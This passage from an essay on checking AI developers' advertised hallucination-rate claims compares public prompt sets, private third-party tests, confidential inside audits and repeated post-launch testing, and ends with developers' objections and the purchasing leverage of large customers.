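| Training on the test | Likely after publication | Less likely, but the developer's servers receive the questions | Auditor can inspect training data | More likely each round, unless the questions change |
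| Cost | Low for outsiders | Moderate | High | Moderate, but continuing |
| Conflicts of interest | Small, since anyone can repeat the test | Depends on who funds the tester | Serious if the developer chooses and pays the auditor | Depends on who funds the tester |
| Silent model updates | A problem unless old versions remain available | Missed between tests | Missed after the audit ends | Often detectable |
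| Can it check the 52.5%? | Yes, if both versions remain available | Only the general direction | Yes | Only the general direction |

Publishing the prompts would be the simplest method, since any researcher could repeat the comparison, but real conversations are hard to publish safely. A medical question with the name removed may still identify the user if it mentions a rare disease, a small town and an unusual job. A developer could publish only conversations from users who agreed to it, or have experts write new prompts of the same kind.

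Published prompts also quickly become less useful, because a later model may learn the answers in training and a model with search may find them on the web the same day. Using fresh prompts for every launch and publishing them afterward would work better. Both tested models would have finished training by then, so researchers could still rerun the comparison by blocking the pages containing the prompts from search.

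Private questions, such as the unpublished part of AA-Omniscience, stay useful longer, but the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. This became a problem with Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, declined to run its verified tests under that condition, and that some other testers withheld their private prompts. A contract that barred the developer from storing test questions would solve much of this problem if the tester trusted the developer to honor it.

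A third party that uses its own questions can't confirm a percentage that a developer measured on different prompts. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis found hallucination rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on its knowledge benchmark. These results support OpenAI's claim that Astra hallucinates less than Sol, but they don't verify the rates OpenAI reported from a different test.

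A government body could keep its test questions private without depending on AI companies for income. NIST began a program of this kind in July 2026, using test data that the models have not seen. But PYMNTS reports that the program will focus at first on large models that handle both images and text. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it won't test ordinary chatbot answers about medicine or law.

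Public funding can also replace a commercial conflict of interest with a political one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that staff at the US government's AI testing center now answer to the White House, which has raised concerns about the center's independence. The center also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and a tester is of little use to buyers if it can't publish the serious faults it finds.

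An auditor inside the company could check the 52.5% figure even if OpenAI never published the prompts. The auditor would first confirm how OpenAI had selected the prompts, search the training data for copies of them, and check that the tested model was the one released to the public. The auditor would then rerun both models, have experts regrade a random sample of claims, and recalculate the result. The auditor would also need to ask for every factuality test that OpenAI ran before launch, since a company that runs ten tests and publishes only the best result can report an accurate but misleading figure.

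The expert sample would have to be fairly large. If experts check 300 randomly chosen claims that the grader accepted and find no errors, the true error rate among accepted claims could still be as high as 1%. In the invented example, the grader could then have missed almost 200 errors, about as many as the new model's corrected total. Checking 3,000 claims and finding no errors would lower that limit to 0.1%, or about 20 missed errors.

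Confidential access raises privacy concerns, because the auditor may read people's medical or legal conversations. To limit this risk, the auditor could work on the developer's computers and take away only totals. Software can also run the auditor's analysis without revealing the raw data. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops such software, has signed a research agreement with NIST's AI testing center, but this doesn't mean that OpenAI or any other developer has agreed to use the software for factuality audits.

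The most serious weakness of an inside audit is that the developer would normally pay for it. An auditor who wants to be hired for the next launch has a reason to avoid an embarrassing finding. An industry fund could instead assign auditors at random and pay them a fixed fee whatever the result. For companies that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, the amended EU law allows the office to appoint independent auditors, order access to AI systems, and fine companies that give it misleading information. However, the office may use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which doesn't require a chatbot's advertised hallucination rate to be correct.

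Repeated testing is the only one of the four methods designed to catch changes after launch. A developer can adjust a model, its search tool or its safety filters without changing the product's name. Anthropic, for example, could retune the classifiers that determined which questions Claude Fable 5 would answer. Outsiders can look for such changes with daily questions like Full Fact's. If a model's error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, a tester would need about 1,140 responses from before the change and another 1,140 from after it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

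A series of tests that begins at launch can't compare the new model with the old one unless the old one remains available. A developer that advertises a reduction in factual errors could keep both versions open to researchers, unchanged, for at least three months. This would use some computing capacity but make the public and third-party methods far more useful.

Checking the 52.5% claim could sensibly start with the missing counts, settings and grader checks, since OpenAI could publish them without releasing any conversations. If the claim then matters enough, for instance because a hospital plans to rely on it, an inside audit would be worth the cost. Repeated tests could show whether the product still performed as well a few months later.

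### Objections from developers

Developers can fairly say they have little time for this before a launch. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely change in the final hours because the model version, settings, harness and grading are all still changing. A company could launch the model first and publish the percentage later. If it prefers to publish at once, it can date the figure and explain any revision, which is the norm Chen suggests. The FTC's rule already requires a company to have its evidence before it advertises.

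Error rates could also mislead, because readers may mistake the rate on difficult prompts for the rate in ordinary use, as one writer seems to have done with GPT-6.1 Terra. Publishing an estimate for ordinary use beside the rate for difficult prompts is better than publishing only a percentage reduction.

Pieces' point about the lack of a common classification applies to chatbots too, since no standard separates a minor error from a major one. Developers can still explain the definition they used. If two companies used different definitions, their error rates still wouldn't be directly comparable, but a buyer could see why. If both also published random samples of their outputs, an outsider could grade both samples by the same definition.

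A harder objection is that disclosure rules may penalize the companies that disclose the most. A developer that publishes an error rate invites criticism and perhaps lawsuits, while a rival can call its model "more trustworthy" and publish nothing. Substantiation law covers objective claims, so it has less force against vague praise, which several legal vendors now use in place of "hallucination-free". Some companies will stop advertising numbers if their only duty is to support the ones they advertise.

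Large customers can counter this by making disclosure a condition of purchase. The US government has begun to connect testing with buying. NIST's AI testing center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. A hospital group could ask every bidder for the eight items above, so that a vendor with no published figures would get the same questions as one with many. Small clinics and individual subscribers lack this bargaining power and would still depend on what vendors choose to publish.
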